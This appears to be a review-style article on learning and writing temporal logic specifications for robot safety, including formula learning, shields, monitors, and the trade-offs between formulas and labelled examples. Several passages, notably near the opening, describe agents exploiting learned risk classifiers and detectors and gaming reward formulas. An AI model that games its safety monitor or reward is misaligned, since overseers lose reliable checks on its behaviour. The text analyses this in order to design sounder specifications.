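A classifier can work well as a monitor and fail once an agent starts to act on its output. Feldman and colleagues observed this with a simulated drone that had to fly around obstacles its controller didn't know about. The drone crashed in 52% of flights. The researchers used 25 of these crashes to learn a region of dangerous states and then tried several ways of steering the drone away from danger:

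| Controller | Flights with a collision |
|---|---|
| Original controller | 52% |
| Switches to a recovery policy when a learned risk score is high | 50% |
| Pays a moderate penalty for entering the dangerous region | 30% |
| Pays a very large penalty for entering the dangerous region | 32% |
| Returns to the path of an earlier safe flight after a warning | 14% |

When the controller avoided the learned region, the remaining crashes clustered around the corners of the obstacles, which the region didn't cover. The recovery policy kept the predicted risk low, but the drone crashed almost as often as it did with the original controller. The researchers suspect the policy led the drone into situations unlike those in the training data, where the risk score was wrong. Returning to earlier safe flights worked better because the drone spent more time in familiar situations.

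An agent rewarded for a low risk score has the same incentive to find the classifier's mistakes. Low and colleagues therefore collect new labels during training for the runs their model is most uncertain about, and Chirra and colleagues do so for runs that contain unfamiliar states. The hospital's staff would have to keep labelling as the robot's behaviour changed. The counter needs no new labels of this kind, but it still relies on a person detector, and the robot could learn to drive where the detector misses people.

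## How is a formula learned from labelled traces?

Formula learning takes a set of accepted traces and a set of rejected ones, and searches for a temporal logic formula, as small as possible, that is true of every accepted trace and false of every rejected one. A classifier trained on the same kind of labels can warn that a run looks dangerous, but it doesn't produce a rule that an engineer could read or a shield could enforce. In passive learning, the program works from a fixed set of traces, while in active learning it also chooses new traces and asks someone to label them.

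The formula has to be small because a large enough one can fit almost any labels. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that a program could find a separate formula for each pair of one accepted and one rejected trace, then join them all with "and" and "or". The result would reproduce the labels but classify new runs poorly. The usual measure of size counts every operator and proposition, so F slow has size 2 and G(person → F slow) has size 5.

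### Several formulas fit the same traces

Suppose a nurse has labelled four runs of the hospital robot:

1. Accepted: {person}; {person, slow}; {person, slow}; {}
2. Rejected: {person}; {person}; {person}; {}
3. Accepted: {}; {}
4. Rejected: {}; {person}; {person}; {person}; {person}

| Formula | Size | Trace 1 (accepted) | Trace 2 (rejected) | Trace 3 (accepted) | Trace 4 (rejected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
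| F slow | 2 | true | false | false (wrong) | false |
| person → F slow | 4 | true | false | true | true (wrong) |
| X(person → slow) | 4 | true | false | true | false |
| G(person → F slow) | 5 | true | false | true | false |
| G(person → N(person → N(person → slow))) | 10 | true | false | true | false |

The last formula uses the weak next to write the hospital's rule more briefly. It means that if a person is near for three steps in a row, the robot must be slow at the third, which is the condition the counter checks.

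Given only the first two traces, a learner would return F slow or X slow. Trace 3 rules out both, because the robot may drive fast through an empty corridor. The formula person → F slow fits the first three traces, but it lacks the "always" (G) that people most often forget. The learner doesn't need a G until it is given trace 4, because in the first three traces the person is either there from the first step or never comes.

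Three of the five formulas fit all four traces. A learner that returns the smallest would pick something like X(person → slow), which restricts the robot only at step 1. One more label would rule out both this formula and G(person → F slow). Both are false of the trace {}; {person}; {}, but the nurse would accept it because it shows a very short visit, during which the hospital lets the robot keep its speed. However, to think of that trace, the nurse would have to know which formulas still fit the labels.

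### Two ways to search

One approach turns the search into a satisfiability (SAT) problem, which means deciding whether a set of variables can be assigned true or false so that a list of conditions holds. Neider and Gavran introduced this for LTL in 2018. The program fixes the formula's size, say two nodes, and creates variables for the operator or proposition at each node and for how the nodes are connected as parent and child. Other variables record whether the part of the formula starting at each node is true at each step of each trace.

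The conditions relate these variables to each other. For example, if node 2 is F and its child is node 1, then node 2 is true at a step exactly when node 1 is true at that step or a later one. The top node must be true at step 0 of every accepted trace and false at step 0 of every rejected one. With *slow* at node 1, trace 1 gives 0110 for node 1 and 1110 for node 2, while trace 2 gives 0000 for both. These values meet all the conditions for the first two traces, so a SAT solver can return F *slow*. When no solution exists, the program tries the next size, so the first formula it finds is as small as possible.

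The other approach is enumeration. The program starts with single propositions, applies every operator to them, then to the results, and so on. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a fast version that stores each formula as rows of bits, one row per trace. On trace 1, *slow* is 0110, and X slow is the same row shifted one place to the left, 1100. If two formulas have the same rows on every trace, as person ∧ F slow and F slow do on traces 1 and 2, the program keeps only one and builds on that one.

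### Why larger formulas are hard to find

Finding a smallest formula is NP-complete, even for restricted parts of LTLf. A program can quickly check a proposed formula against the traces, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can always find a smallest one in polynomial time.

Learning a formula is hard because the formula has to be small. Suppose a program has a set of formulas and has to combine some of them with "and" and "or" to separate the accepted traces from the rejected ones. Bathie and colleagues prove that this is possible exactly when, for every accepted and every rejected trace, some formula in the set is true of the accepted one and false of the rejected one. That is easy to check, but finding the smallest combination is NP-complete because it includes the set cover problem. If each formula is true of a few accepted traces and of no rejected ones, the program has to cover all the accepted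 traces with as few formulas as possible.

Their tool, Bolt, uses this division. It enumerates all formulas up to size 8, beyond which there are too many. If none fits, it stops adding temporal operators and combines the formulas it already has, keeping only the 100 most accurate combinations of each size. If that fails, it splits the accepted or the rejected traces in half, solves each half separately and joins the answers. The result always fits the traces if any combination does, but it may not be the smallest.

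Bathie and colleagues collected 15,595 tasks, with traces of 16 to 64 steps and usually 5 to 100 traces of each kind. Within a limit of 60 seconds, Bolt solved 92% of them and Scarlet, the previous best tool for ordinary processors, solved 74%. Bolt was more than 100 times faster on over 70% of the tasks, and its formulas were as small or smaller on 98%. The gap was widest on a family of 500 tasks in which the rejected traces differ from a single accepted trace by only a few bits. Bolt solved 304 of these and Scarlet solved 3. A tool for graphics processors solved 99% of the 11,038 tasks that it could handle, against Bolt's 93%, but it can't process traces of 64 steps or more.

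A task counts as solved when the formula separates the traces, even if it doesn't resemble the formula that generated them, so X(person → slow) would count as a full solution for the nurse's four traces. Faster search therefore helps with only part of the hospital's problem.

### Restricting the form of the formula

An engineer often knows something about the rule before seeing any traces, such as that it should apply throughout the run. Zhang and colleagues let the engineer state this knowledge as constraints on the formula. In their example, a robot moves between regions A, B and R, where R is dangerous. The robot goes from A to B and stays there in the accepted trace, and goes from B to R and stays there in the rejected one. The formula A ∧ X G B correctly separates the two traces, but it requires every run to start in A and then remain in B, when the engineer only wanted to stop the robot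 getting stuck in R.

Adding more traces doesn't always fix this. In their example of two processes that share a resource, the same proposition is true at the start of every run, so that proposition alone fits any number of accepted traces. The user can instead require a formula of the form G φ, where φ contains no temporal operators, and ask for one that mentions the two critical sections (the parts of the program that use the resource) as much as possible. Zhang and colleagues' tool, Atlas, then returns G ¬(critical₀ ∧ critical₁), which means that the two processes never use the resource at the same time.

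The same method can adjust an existing rule. For a radiation therapy machine, the original rule G(xray → spreader) requires a protective spreader to be in place whenever the machine is in X-ray mode. This also forbids harmless states that occur while the machine is changing mode. Atlas can learn G((xray ∧ fired) → spreader) from labelled traces and a constraint that the new rule may only weaken the old one.

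Atlas solved 113 of 138 problems of this kind, with a limit of three minutes for each. A tool based on Neider and Gavran's method, which had to list formulas until one met the constraints, solved 35. A third tool, which accepts only templates with gaps to fill, solved 13. The researchers built the problems from their own use cases, so these problems suit Atlas well.

In the hospital example, requiring the form G φ would rule out X(person → slow) and every other formula that lacks an outer "always". The learner might then return G(person → F slow), which is closer to the intended rule but still lets the robot slow down an hour too late. Users also have to write the constraints in first-order logic, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is difficult for non-experts. An engineer who can write them may not need much help with temporal logic.

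### Letting the program choose the traces

In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang ask less of the user. Earlier active learners expected the user to judge whether a whole formula was right and, if not, to construct a trace that showed why. Here the user only labels traces and can answer a few optional questions in plain language. The method works like this:

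1. The user labels some initial traces.
2. The learner lists every formula up to a certain size that agrees with the labels, and takes a smallest one as its current hypothesis.
3. It compares the hypothesis with another formula on the list, called a rival, and searches for a trace on which the two disagree. If there is none, the two are equivalent and it drops the rival.
4. If there is such a trace, the user labels it. Whatever the label, it contradicts either the hypothesis or the rival. The learner discards that formula and every other formula that disagrees with the label.
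5. If the hypothesis was wrong, the rival takes its place. The learner stops when no formula left on the list differs from the hypothesis.

To find a trace in step 3, the learner first tries a pool of short ones. If none works, it follows both formulas through longer and longer traces and keeps track of what each still requires. For example, if the formulas are slow U dock and F dock, a first step at which neither proposition is true rules out satisfying slow U dock but not F dock. If the robot docks at the next step, the trace satisfies only F dock, so {}; {dock} is a suitable question.

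Roy and Huang follow one run in detail. A service robot picks up objects and delivers them, and the user wants every pickup to lead to a delivery with no other pickup in between:

G(pickup → X(¬pickup U deliver))

The user starts by accepting {pickup}; {deliver} and rejecting {pickup, deliver}, in which both happen at the same step. The learner asks whether something required is missing, and the user answers that a delivery should follow a pickup. The learner turns this hint into G(pickup → F deliver) and first searches the formulas consistent with it. At one point its hypothesis is G(pickup → F X deliver) and the rival is the formula the user has in mind. The two formulas classify {pickup}; {pickup}; {deliver} differently. In this trace, the robot picks up a second object before delivering the first. The user rejects the trace, so the rival becomes the new hypothesis. The learner keeps it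 through every later comparison and finishes after 16 labels, compared with 20 without the hint.

The full evaluation covered 36 target formulas in 5,540 runs. For 20 targets, the learner could query any sequence of events. The other 16 belonged to four simulated environments, such as a taxi that collects a passenger, and the learner could only query sequences that were possible there. When the learner compared the hypothesis with every rival and had no misleading hints, it always found a formula equivalent to the target. Starting from ten initial traces, it needed an average of 6.2 more labels when any sequence was allowed and 2.5 in the environments. The 2.5 is a difference between averages, since some environment runs used only five labels in total.

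The learner needs few labels because each one can rule out a large share of the candidate formulas. For target formulas of size 7, it generated up to 5.1 million candidates and needed 20.9 labels on average. If each label halved a list of 5.1 million, it would take about 22 labels to leave one formula.

The learner needs fewer labels in these environments because some different formulas are true of the same runs. In the taxi environment, "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver them" are equivalent because nobody can deliver a passenger who isn't in the taxi. But this also means the learned formula depends on the environment. If a person in the hospital's simulator could be near the robot only at the first step of a run, the learner couldn't distinguish person → F slow from G(person → F slow), and it might return the version without G ("always").

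Correct hints reduced the number of labels by up to 16%. When the learner used a wrong hint only to decide which competing formulas to try first, it still found every target formula, but using hints this way saves few labels. When it used a wrong hint to restrict the search, its success rate fell to between 54% and 74%, depending on the test.

The experiments did not test the hardest part of asking people, which is that they make mistakes. The user was played by a program that knew the target formula and labelled every trace correctly. The learner permanently discards every formula that disagrees with a label, so a single wrong label removes the right formula. A nurse who mislabelled 5% of traces at random would have only a 44% chance of getting 16 labels right in a row.

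Roy and Huang also set the size limit to one more than the size of the target, which a real user wouldn't know. Raising the limit takes a lot of time and memory. A run with a limit of 9 generated 31.4 million formulas and took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. A SAT-based version needed much less memory, but it finished only two of eight such runs within ten minutes. The hospital's rule has size 10 even in its short form, and a version without the loophole for people who step in and out of range would be larger. If the nurse has that version in mind but the search doesn't include it, the learner may never ask about a person who comes back.

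### When the labels or the traces are wrong

Some passive learners allow a fixed share of the labels to be wrong and look for a small formula that agrees with the rest. This protects against labelling mistakes, but it can also make the learner miss rare problems. If only one of 20 labelled runs shows the robot using the loophole, a tolerance of 5% lets the learner ignore that run.

The traces can be wrong too, because a detector may have missed a person. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) replaces each recorded trace with a group of traces that might have occurred. The group contains every trace that differs from the recorded one in at most k facts. A trace with two steps and two propositions contains four facts, so for k = 1 the group has five members, the recorded trace and four altered ones. At least one member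 of the group has to satisfy the formula if the recorded trace was accepted, or violate it if the recorded trace was rejected. The learner may choose a formula that fails this condition for a limited share of the groups.

Their results are preliminary, as they say themselves. In one test, the true rule was that when a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step:

G((hot ∧ occupied) → X ac)

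After the researchers corrupted some of the traces, their method returned G(ac → occupied) in three of four cases. This formula forbids cooling an empty room, and a system that never switches on would satisfy it. Across all ten cases in the paper, the method never recovered the true formula exactly. It usually came closer than a learner that assumed the traces were uncorrupted, which returned formulas such as X hot.

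The groups also grow quickly. A detector that misses the person at every third step makes six errors in a visit of 20 steps. Two propositions over 20 steps give 40 facts, and about 4.6 million traces differ from the recorded one in six facts or fewer. It would be much easier to fix such a regular fault in the detector than to learn a formula despite it.

### Learning a rule while training the agent

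So far, the labelled runs have come from outside the learning agent. If the agent produces them while it learns, each improvement in the rule can change how the agent behaves, which can then expose faults in the rule. Yifru and Baheri (2023), in *Joint Learning of Policy with Unknown Temporal Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tried this on small grids where the agent did not at first know its goal's location or the time limit.

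The method began with 1,000 random traces, each labelled safe or unsafe. A run counted as unsafe if it broke the hidden constraint or failed to reach the goal. An evolutionary algorithm generated random STL formulas, scored them by how well they separated safe from unsafe traces, discarded the worse half, and altered and recombined the rest. The agent then trained with the robustness of the resulting formula as its reward. Its new runs were labelled, and the cycle repeated.

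| Grid | Unsafe runs in the first batch | Unsafe runs in the last batch | Traces that the learned formula misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 73.2% | 1.2% | 2% |
| 8 × 8 | 86.7% | 4.3% | 4% |
| 10 × 10 | 91.4% | 11.1% | 6% |

Yifru and Baheri describe the labeller as a human expert, but in their experiments a program computed the labels from the true constraint. This guaranteed that the labels were consistent and that some STL formula fit them, which isn't guaranteed when the labels come from a human expert such as a nurse.

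*Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (Yifru and Baheri, 2024) used harder simulated tasks but gave the learner the form of the rule, so it only had to find the numbers. In one task, a two-legged runner had to stay below an unknown speed. In another, a robot had to stay between two unknown boundaries. In the last, a robot had to avoid eight hazards of known size, so the learner had to find 16 coordinates. The learner started with 20 labelled traces and received 50 more in each round. It took 6 rounds for the speed limit, 9 for the boundaries and 17 for the hazards, or about 320, 470 and 870 labels. A program again computed the labels from the true constraint.

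| Task | Violations per run without a rule | With the learned rule | With the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 957.6 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Boundaries | 390.3 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| Hazards | 48.8 | 24.3 | 4.9 |

The learned rule nearly eliminated violations in the speed task and roughly halved them in the hazard task. Because the rule is a formula, its errors are much easier to diagnose than the same errors in a neural network would be. The learned speed limit was 3.35 instead of 3.21, which is slightly too lenient. The rule also placed one hazard, with a radius of only 0.4, about 0.6 units from its true position, which left the centre of the real hazard unprotected.

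All three rules have the form G ¬unsafe, where *unsafe* depends only on the current state. The experiments therefore show that the method can learn thresholds and positions from labels on whole runs, but they don't test whether it can learn a rule that depends on history, like the hospital's.

### What the labels can't supply

The hospital can use a learned formula in a monitor or a shield like any other formula. The formula doesn't have to be perfect, because an engineer can compare its numbers with the robot's braking distance and correct it by hand.

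A learner can only use the propositions it has. Suppose a nurse accepts a run in which the robot passes someone behind a glass partition and rejects one in which it passes someone in the corridor. If there is no proposition for the glass, the two traces can be identical, in which case no formula can be true of one and false of the other. A learner that tolerates no errors will then fail, so the engineer can at least see that something is missing, but one that tolerates errors may treat one of the labels as a mistake.

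Someone also has to decide whether to accept the learned formula, which people did badly in the capture-the-flag experiments. Testing it on more labelled runs can miss many errors. Roy and Huang tried this check on a version of their learner that stopped as soon as none of the three top-ranked rival formulas led to a question, and so returned a wrong formula in 135 environment runs. Using 300 random test runs for each formula exposed only 21 of the 135. The wrong formulas it missed disagreed with the right one on at most 0.2% of random runs. But an agent trained to make quick deliveries doesn't act at random, and its training will favour those few runs if they are faster.

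## When is a formula the better specification, and when are examples?

*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), a review, describes two main ways to design a temporal logic specification. An engineer can enter the rule, either as a formula or in an easier-to-use form that a program translates, or have a program learn it from examples of good and perhaps bad behaviour. Few experiments have had the same people do both.

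### The same rules shown, written and described

Cuellar, Siu and Shah (2025), in *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration*, ran such an experiment with 35 adults. The task was to arrange two to four red, two to four green and two to four blue rectangles on a table, together with four walls that formed an open box. Each participant went through five stages:

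1. They arranged the objects five times however they liked, as practice.
2. They looked at eight finished arrangements, which the researchers had prepared to satisfy 12 rules. They didn't see the rules.
3. They made eight arrangements of their own that followed every pattern they had noticed.
4. They described the patterns in plain English.
5. They learned a small formal language for relations such as "north of" and "touching", and wrote the patterns in it.

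A program then inferred a specification from the eight arrangements made in stage 3. It listed the rules that were true of all eight and kept those that random placement had less than a 5% chance of satisfying. Suppose the rule is that every red object touches another red one, and half of randomly placed red objects do. With three red objects in each of eight arrangements, the chance that all 24 would do so is about 1 in 17 million, so the program would keep the rule. If 95% of randomly placed objects satisfied a rule, all 24 would satisfy it 29% of the time, and the program would drop it.

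The table gives the share of participants whose specification included each kind of rule:

| Kind of rule | Inferred from arrangements | Written in the formal language | Described in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour is north or east of another | 100% | 80–86% | 94% |
| Every object touches another of its colour | 100% | 20% | 83% |
| Every object sits in a corner formed by walls or other objects | 88–91% | 6–9% | 63% |
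| Every object is inside the box | 74–88% | 0–3% | 3% |

The program also used each participant's two specifications to generate two new arrangements. Participants mostly agreed that the one based on their own arrangements matched the patterns they had in mind, and mostly disagreed that the one based on their written formulas did.

The last row of the table shows that only one of 35 people mentioned in English that the objects belong in the box. The others presumably thought it too obvious to say, but a robot that followed their instructions literally could have left everything outside the box.

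The study has several limits. Its rules are about space, so nobody had to express "until" or "within two steps", and it doesn't show how well people would demonstrate a rule about time. Participants started from prepared arrangements that already satisfied all 12 rules, so someone who copied carefully could reproduce a rule without noticing it, and the program would still find it. They used the formal language last and had only just learned it. The table counts the intended rules that each specification included, but not any unintended ones that the program added.

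The test for chance can also miss an important safety rule. A hospital delivery robot, for example, must never enter the MRI scanner's room, because the magnet can pull in metal objects. But if the robot's errands seldom take it near that room, it would stay out in most runs even without the rule, so its good runs would be weak evidence that the room is forbidden.

### A comparison in which neither method won

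*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compared labels with rules on a different task, filtering comments on YouTube videos about gun control. The 37 participants, who had no programming experience, each began by marking 100 comments as "keep" or "remove", which gave the researchers an answer key for each person. Participants then spent 15 minutes with each of three systems, in random order. One system learned from labelled comments, one applied keyword rules, and one prompted a version of GPT-4 with written instructions.

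Labels and rules produced filters of about equal accuracy, but rule-based filters were right about ten percentage points more often when they removed a comment. The written instructions caught the most unwanted comments, over 20 points more than either other method, and today's language models would probably do even better. Participants found labelling the least frustrating. They preferred it when they had a sense of what they disliked but no clear criterion, and preferred rules when they wanted to block a particular topic.

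These rules matched keywords in single comments, so the result is weak evidence about temporal logic. But it suggests caution about generalising from the box-packing study, where examples did much better. The examples in that study followed a short list of rules, and the program searched a language that could express them, whereas the participants' taste in comments followed no such list. A hospital's idea of acceptable behaviour is probably somewhere between the two.

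### What each can guarantee

Examples can support a statistical claim about an agent. Suppose staff watch n independent runs of the hospital robot and find all of them acceptable. If the robot actually violated the hospital's intent in 1 run out of 1,000, the chance of seeing n clean runs would be 0.999ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower, the staff need this chance to be at most 5%:

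n ≥ ln 20 / 0.001 ≈ 3,000

Watching those 3,000 runs takes 100 hours at two minutes each. If one of the runs turns out to be unacceptable, the same claim needs about 4,700 runs. If the staff overlook a fifth of the bad runs at random, it needs about 3,750 runs with no bad ones spotted. No number of runs is enough if they always overlook the same kind of bad run. The claim is also modest, because a robot that makes 200 deliveries a day and violates the intent once in 1,000 runs would violate it every five days on average.

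The claim also no longer applies once the agent or its surroundings change. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested a shirt-folding robot, which succeeded in 13 of 20 runs. They later reorganised their laboratory, without meaning to change anything that mattered to the robot. When they repeated the test from the same starting positions, it failed all eight runs. With a success rate still at 65%, that would happen about once in 4,400 times.

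A formula speeds up the counting, since a monitor can check 3,000 recorded runs in moments. But the count only shows how often the runs satisfy the formula, and it no longer applies once the agent is retrained. A formula has a larger advantage in a proof, which covers every run that the model allows, including one that would happen once in a million deliveries. A proof about a shield also still holds after retraining, because the shield restricts whatever policy the agent has.

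However, the proof holds only relative to the formula, the labelling function and the model, and all three can be wrong for the hospital robot. The formula accepts a robot that speeds past a visitor who keeps stepping in and out of range. The labelling function may miss people in wheelchairs, and the model may assume a dry floor. The proof would still be valid in each case, but watching a single run could reveal the problem.

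Guarantees are also harder to get once the hospital accepts some risk. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can always keep the risk within a given limit without interfering with some agents that already stay within it. The proof uses a small example. In hospital terms, a robot is equally likely to be sent to ward A or ward B, each ward has a shortcut that is certain to cause a violation, and the limit is 50%. A robot that takes the shortcut only in ward A is within the limit, but one that takes it in both wards always causes a violation. When a robot in ward A is about to take the shortcut, the shield can't distinguish between the two, because it has no information about what the robot would have done in ward B. This problem doesn't arise for rules that allow no risk.

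### Situations nobody planned for

An example contains many details that the person who gave it didn't care about. In *Distill*, Li and Porfirio (2026) asked 61 people to instruct a simulated hospital robot. About half had a fixed goal, that a patient must have ibuprofen and a doctor must have an X-ray file. They wrote the task in English and then built a step-by-step list of actions, which works like a single example that the robot has to follow literally. A program removed the steps that later steps implied, then asked which of the remaining actions mattered in themselves and which mattered only for their result.

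The researchers then moved the items around the hospital. For the 21 people whose instructions achieved both goals, the robot needed 25.1 steps on average to follow the original lists, compared with 22.3 before the move. With the lists reduced to what people cared about, it needed 17.8. A robot told to pick up the ibuprofen in one room goes there even if the ibuprofen is now somewhere else, whereas the formula F patient_has_ibuprofen applies to any layout. Examples from different layouts would have helped a learning program identify which steps were incidental, but someone would have had to think of varying the layout.

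Anyone who understands a formula can predict how it applies to new situations, but the resulting behavior may be unwanted. During a fire alarm, the hospital's rule would keep the robot moving slowly along a corridor full of people trying to get past it. Staff who watched a recording of a fire drill would notice this problem at once. A classifier trained on their labels from ordinary days might or might not handle the alarm correctly, and nobody could tell without testing it.

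### Skill, labour and revision

Few hospital staff have the skill to write formulas, and even researchers who had studied temporal logic got more than a quarter of theirs wrong. Labelling examples takes little training, but it takes many hours from people who know the ward. With a formula, most of the work comes at the start. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend signal temporal logic for judging real robots partly because a program can score every run once the formula and the sensor signals are in place, although getting those signals from a physical robot is the hard part. They used one formula to score all the runs of six policies that pushed a bowl across a table.

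A formula is usually easier to revise than a set of labelled runs if the change concerns something the formula already mentions. If the hospital decides that the robot must slow down within one step instead of two, the engineer changes F[0,2] to F[0,1]. With labelled runs, staff would have to find every accepted run in which the robot slowed down only at the third step of a visit, relabel it as rejected, and retrain the classifier. If they missed some, the labels would contradict each other.

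Wang and colleagues saw a similar difference with their comment filters. People could see which rule had removed a comment and could fix simple omissions, such as a missing spelling. They couldn't trace a mistake by the label-based filter to a particular label. But knowing the cause didn't always help, because some keywords appear in both harmless and hostile comments. The precision of the rule-based filters fell gradually during the first five minutes and then levelled off, as people found it easier to add new rules than to refine old ones.

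### Can an outsider audit it?

An inspector who wasn't there when the hospital wrote its specification has to work out what it requires. A formula is short enough to examine, and its flaws are open to anyone who can read it. The formula for pushing the bowl is a good example:

G(contact > 100 → height > 0.25)

The formula requires the tip of the robot's arm to stay above a certain height whenever it touches something, so that it doesn't scrape the table. The contact sensor reads about 20 when the arm touches nothing, so a run where the arm never reached the bowl had a robustness of about 80. Runs where the arm touched the bowl scored close to zero, which means the highest scores went to runs that failed at the task. An inspector could predict this from the formula and the sensor's range without watching any runs. For a formula about *person*, the inspector would also need access to the person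 detector.

Someone who knows no logic can inspect labelled runs by watching them and judging whether the labels seem right. But a label doesn't record why it was given. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe a robot that poured ice into a sink, hesitated, and tipped the cup over as it put it down. Three of them watched the run, and two called it a failure while the third called it a success. An inspector who found this run labelled "success" couldn't tell whether tipping the cup was allowed or whether the labeller had cared only about the ice. They recommend writing detailed criteria before the test and having someone other than the writer apply them. An inspector can then check the labels against the written criteria.

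### The best case for each side

Some engineers want a shield to enforce a few simple rules, without trying to formalise everything else. Their best case is the rule that keeps the robot out of the MRI room. The robot knows its position from a map, so the rule needs only one proposition, and G ¬mri_room has no time window or exception to get wrong. A violation could kill someone, so the hospital can't wait for examples. If the robot would enter the room once in 100,000 runs, staff would have to watch about 300,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it happen. A shield keeps the robot out from the first day of training. Because the rule allows no risk, the shield also doesn't have to interfere with any agent that already obeys it, as Heck and colleagues point out.

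People who favour examples argue that intent is easier to recognise than to state. Their best evidence comes from informal instructions. Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, showed 50 people videos of 15 tasks and asked what they would tell another person to do. The average instruction had 9.1 words for tasks with a single movement, such as putting a banana in a bowl, and 15.8 words for tasks with three or more. People described every movement separately in the simplest tasks, but only 21% of the movements in the longest ones. The share of actions, objects and destinations that they mentioned in any form fell from 95% to 74%.

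Leaving details out of instructions is sensible when talking to people, who can work out the rest. Nobody fills in the details that a formula omits, and robots are still bad at inferring missing details. When Xu and Wu left the objects and destinations out of otherwise complete instructions, the success rate of the best of three robot-control models fell from 38% to 27%.

People also state requirements they may not have. In the study by Li and Porfirio, the fixed goal did not require any order, yet 77% of the people who received it used words such as "then" or "after". One participant did care about the order, because they thought patients should get their medicine before staff got their files. Others may have just been listing things one after another. A translator that turned every "then" into a temporal operator would have made the order a requirement whether or not the person meant it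 as one.

Formulas suit some of the hospital's requirements and examples suit others, and how often a violation occurs is a good guide to which to use. If the robot blocks a doorway in 1 run out of 20, staff who watch 60 runs will almost certainly see it and can label it without having foreseen it. They are unlikely ever to see a one-in-100,000 event, so someone has to think of it in advance and write a formula that rules it out. Neither method catches rare dangers that nobody thinks of, or harms that don't show in the run, such as a delivery of the wrong medicine that looks like any other delivery.

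### Combining the two

The obvious compromise is to write formulas for the hard limits and use people's judgements for everything else. In *Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019), for example, users drew up traffic rules for a robot and then revised them by giving feedback on its behaviour. In the comment-filter study, people mixed methods on their own. When their written instructions didn't work, they pasted in comments that the filter had misjudged or wrote lists of forbidden words.

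Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, developed a version in which preferences can never override the formula. An expert writes the formula in signal temporal logic, and a program learns a positive weight for each part of it from people's comparisons of runs. Suppose the hospital's formula requires the robot to stay a metre away from people and to arrive within ten minutes. Each run has a margin for both, and its score is the smaller of the two after weighting:

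| Run | Distance margin (metres) | Time margin (minutes) | Score with equal weights | Score with time × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | −0.1 | 2.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

With equal weights, run B scores highest. If staff prefer A because it gives patients more room, the program can multiply the time margin by 4. The time margin is then less often the smaller of the two, so distance more often decides the score. Run C came too close to someone, so its score is negative, and multiplying by a positive number can't make it positive. It ranks below A and B whatever the staff prefer.

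In a simulated navigation task, reversing one of the researchers' five invented preferences was enough to change the robot's route. For a test on real data, they used Formula 1 races at Monza, with the finishing order in place of human preferences. The formula had five parts, including starting position, lap times and pit stops. The program learned weights for these parts from three earlier races, then ordered 85% of the pairs of cars correctly for the 2025 race. When the researchers left lap times out of the formula, accuracy rose from 85% to 90% on the earlier races but fell to 65% on the 2025 race, because the program had fitted the remaining weights to chance details of the earlier races. So preferences can adjust the balance between the parts of a formula, but they can't supply a part that the expert forgot. Karagulle and colleagues name the need for such an expert as the main limitation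 of their method.

Other combinations keep the formula separate from what the agent learns. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) enforces signal temporal logic rules throughout training, while the agent learns its task from an ordinary reward. The tests were in simulation. A hospital could get that reward from staff labels, and staff would then judge only runs that already respect the hard limits.

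Recorded runs can also make a strict shield less restrictive. Heck and colleagues start from a shield that permits only the safest actions and then go through a log of what agents tried to do in particular situations. The shield permits an action from the log if the total risk stays within the limit. In their experiments, these shields allowed much more than other shields with the same guarantee, though they sometimes needed very large logs.

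The hospital could also use each part to check the other. If staff reject a run that satisfies every formula, either a rule is missing or the run violated a preference that belongs with the labels. A nurse who rejects the run with the visitor stepping in and out of range has found the loophole without reading the formula. If staff accept a run that violates a formula, the rule may be too strict, or they may have missed something the monitor detected. Someone has to review the runs on which the staff and the formulas disagree, and decide which part to change, but they don't have to review the rest.
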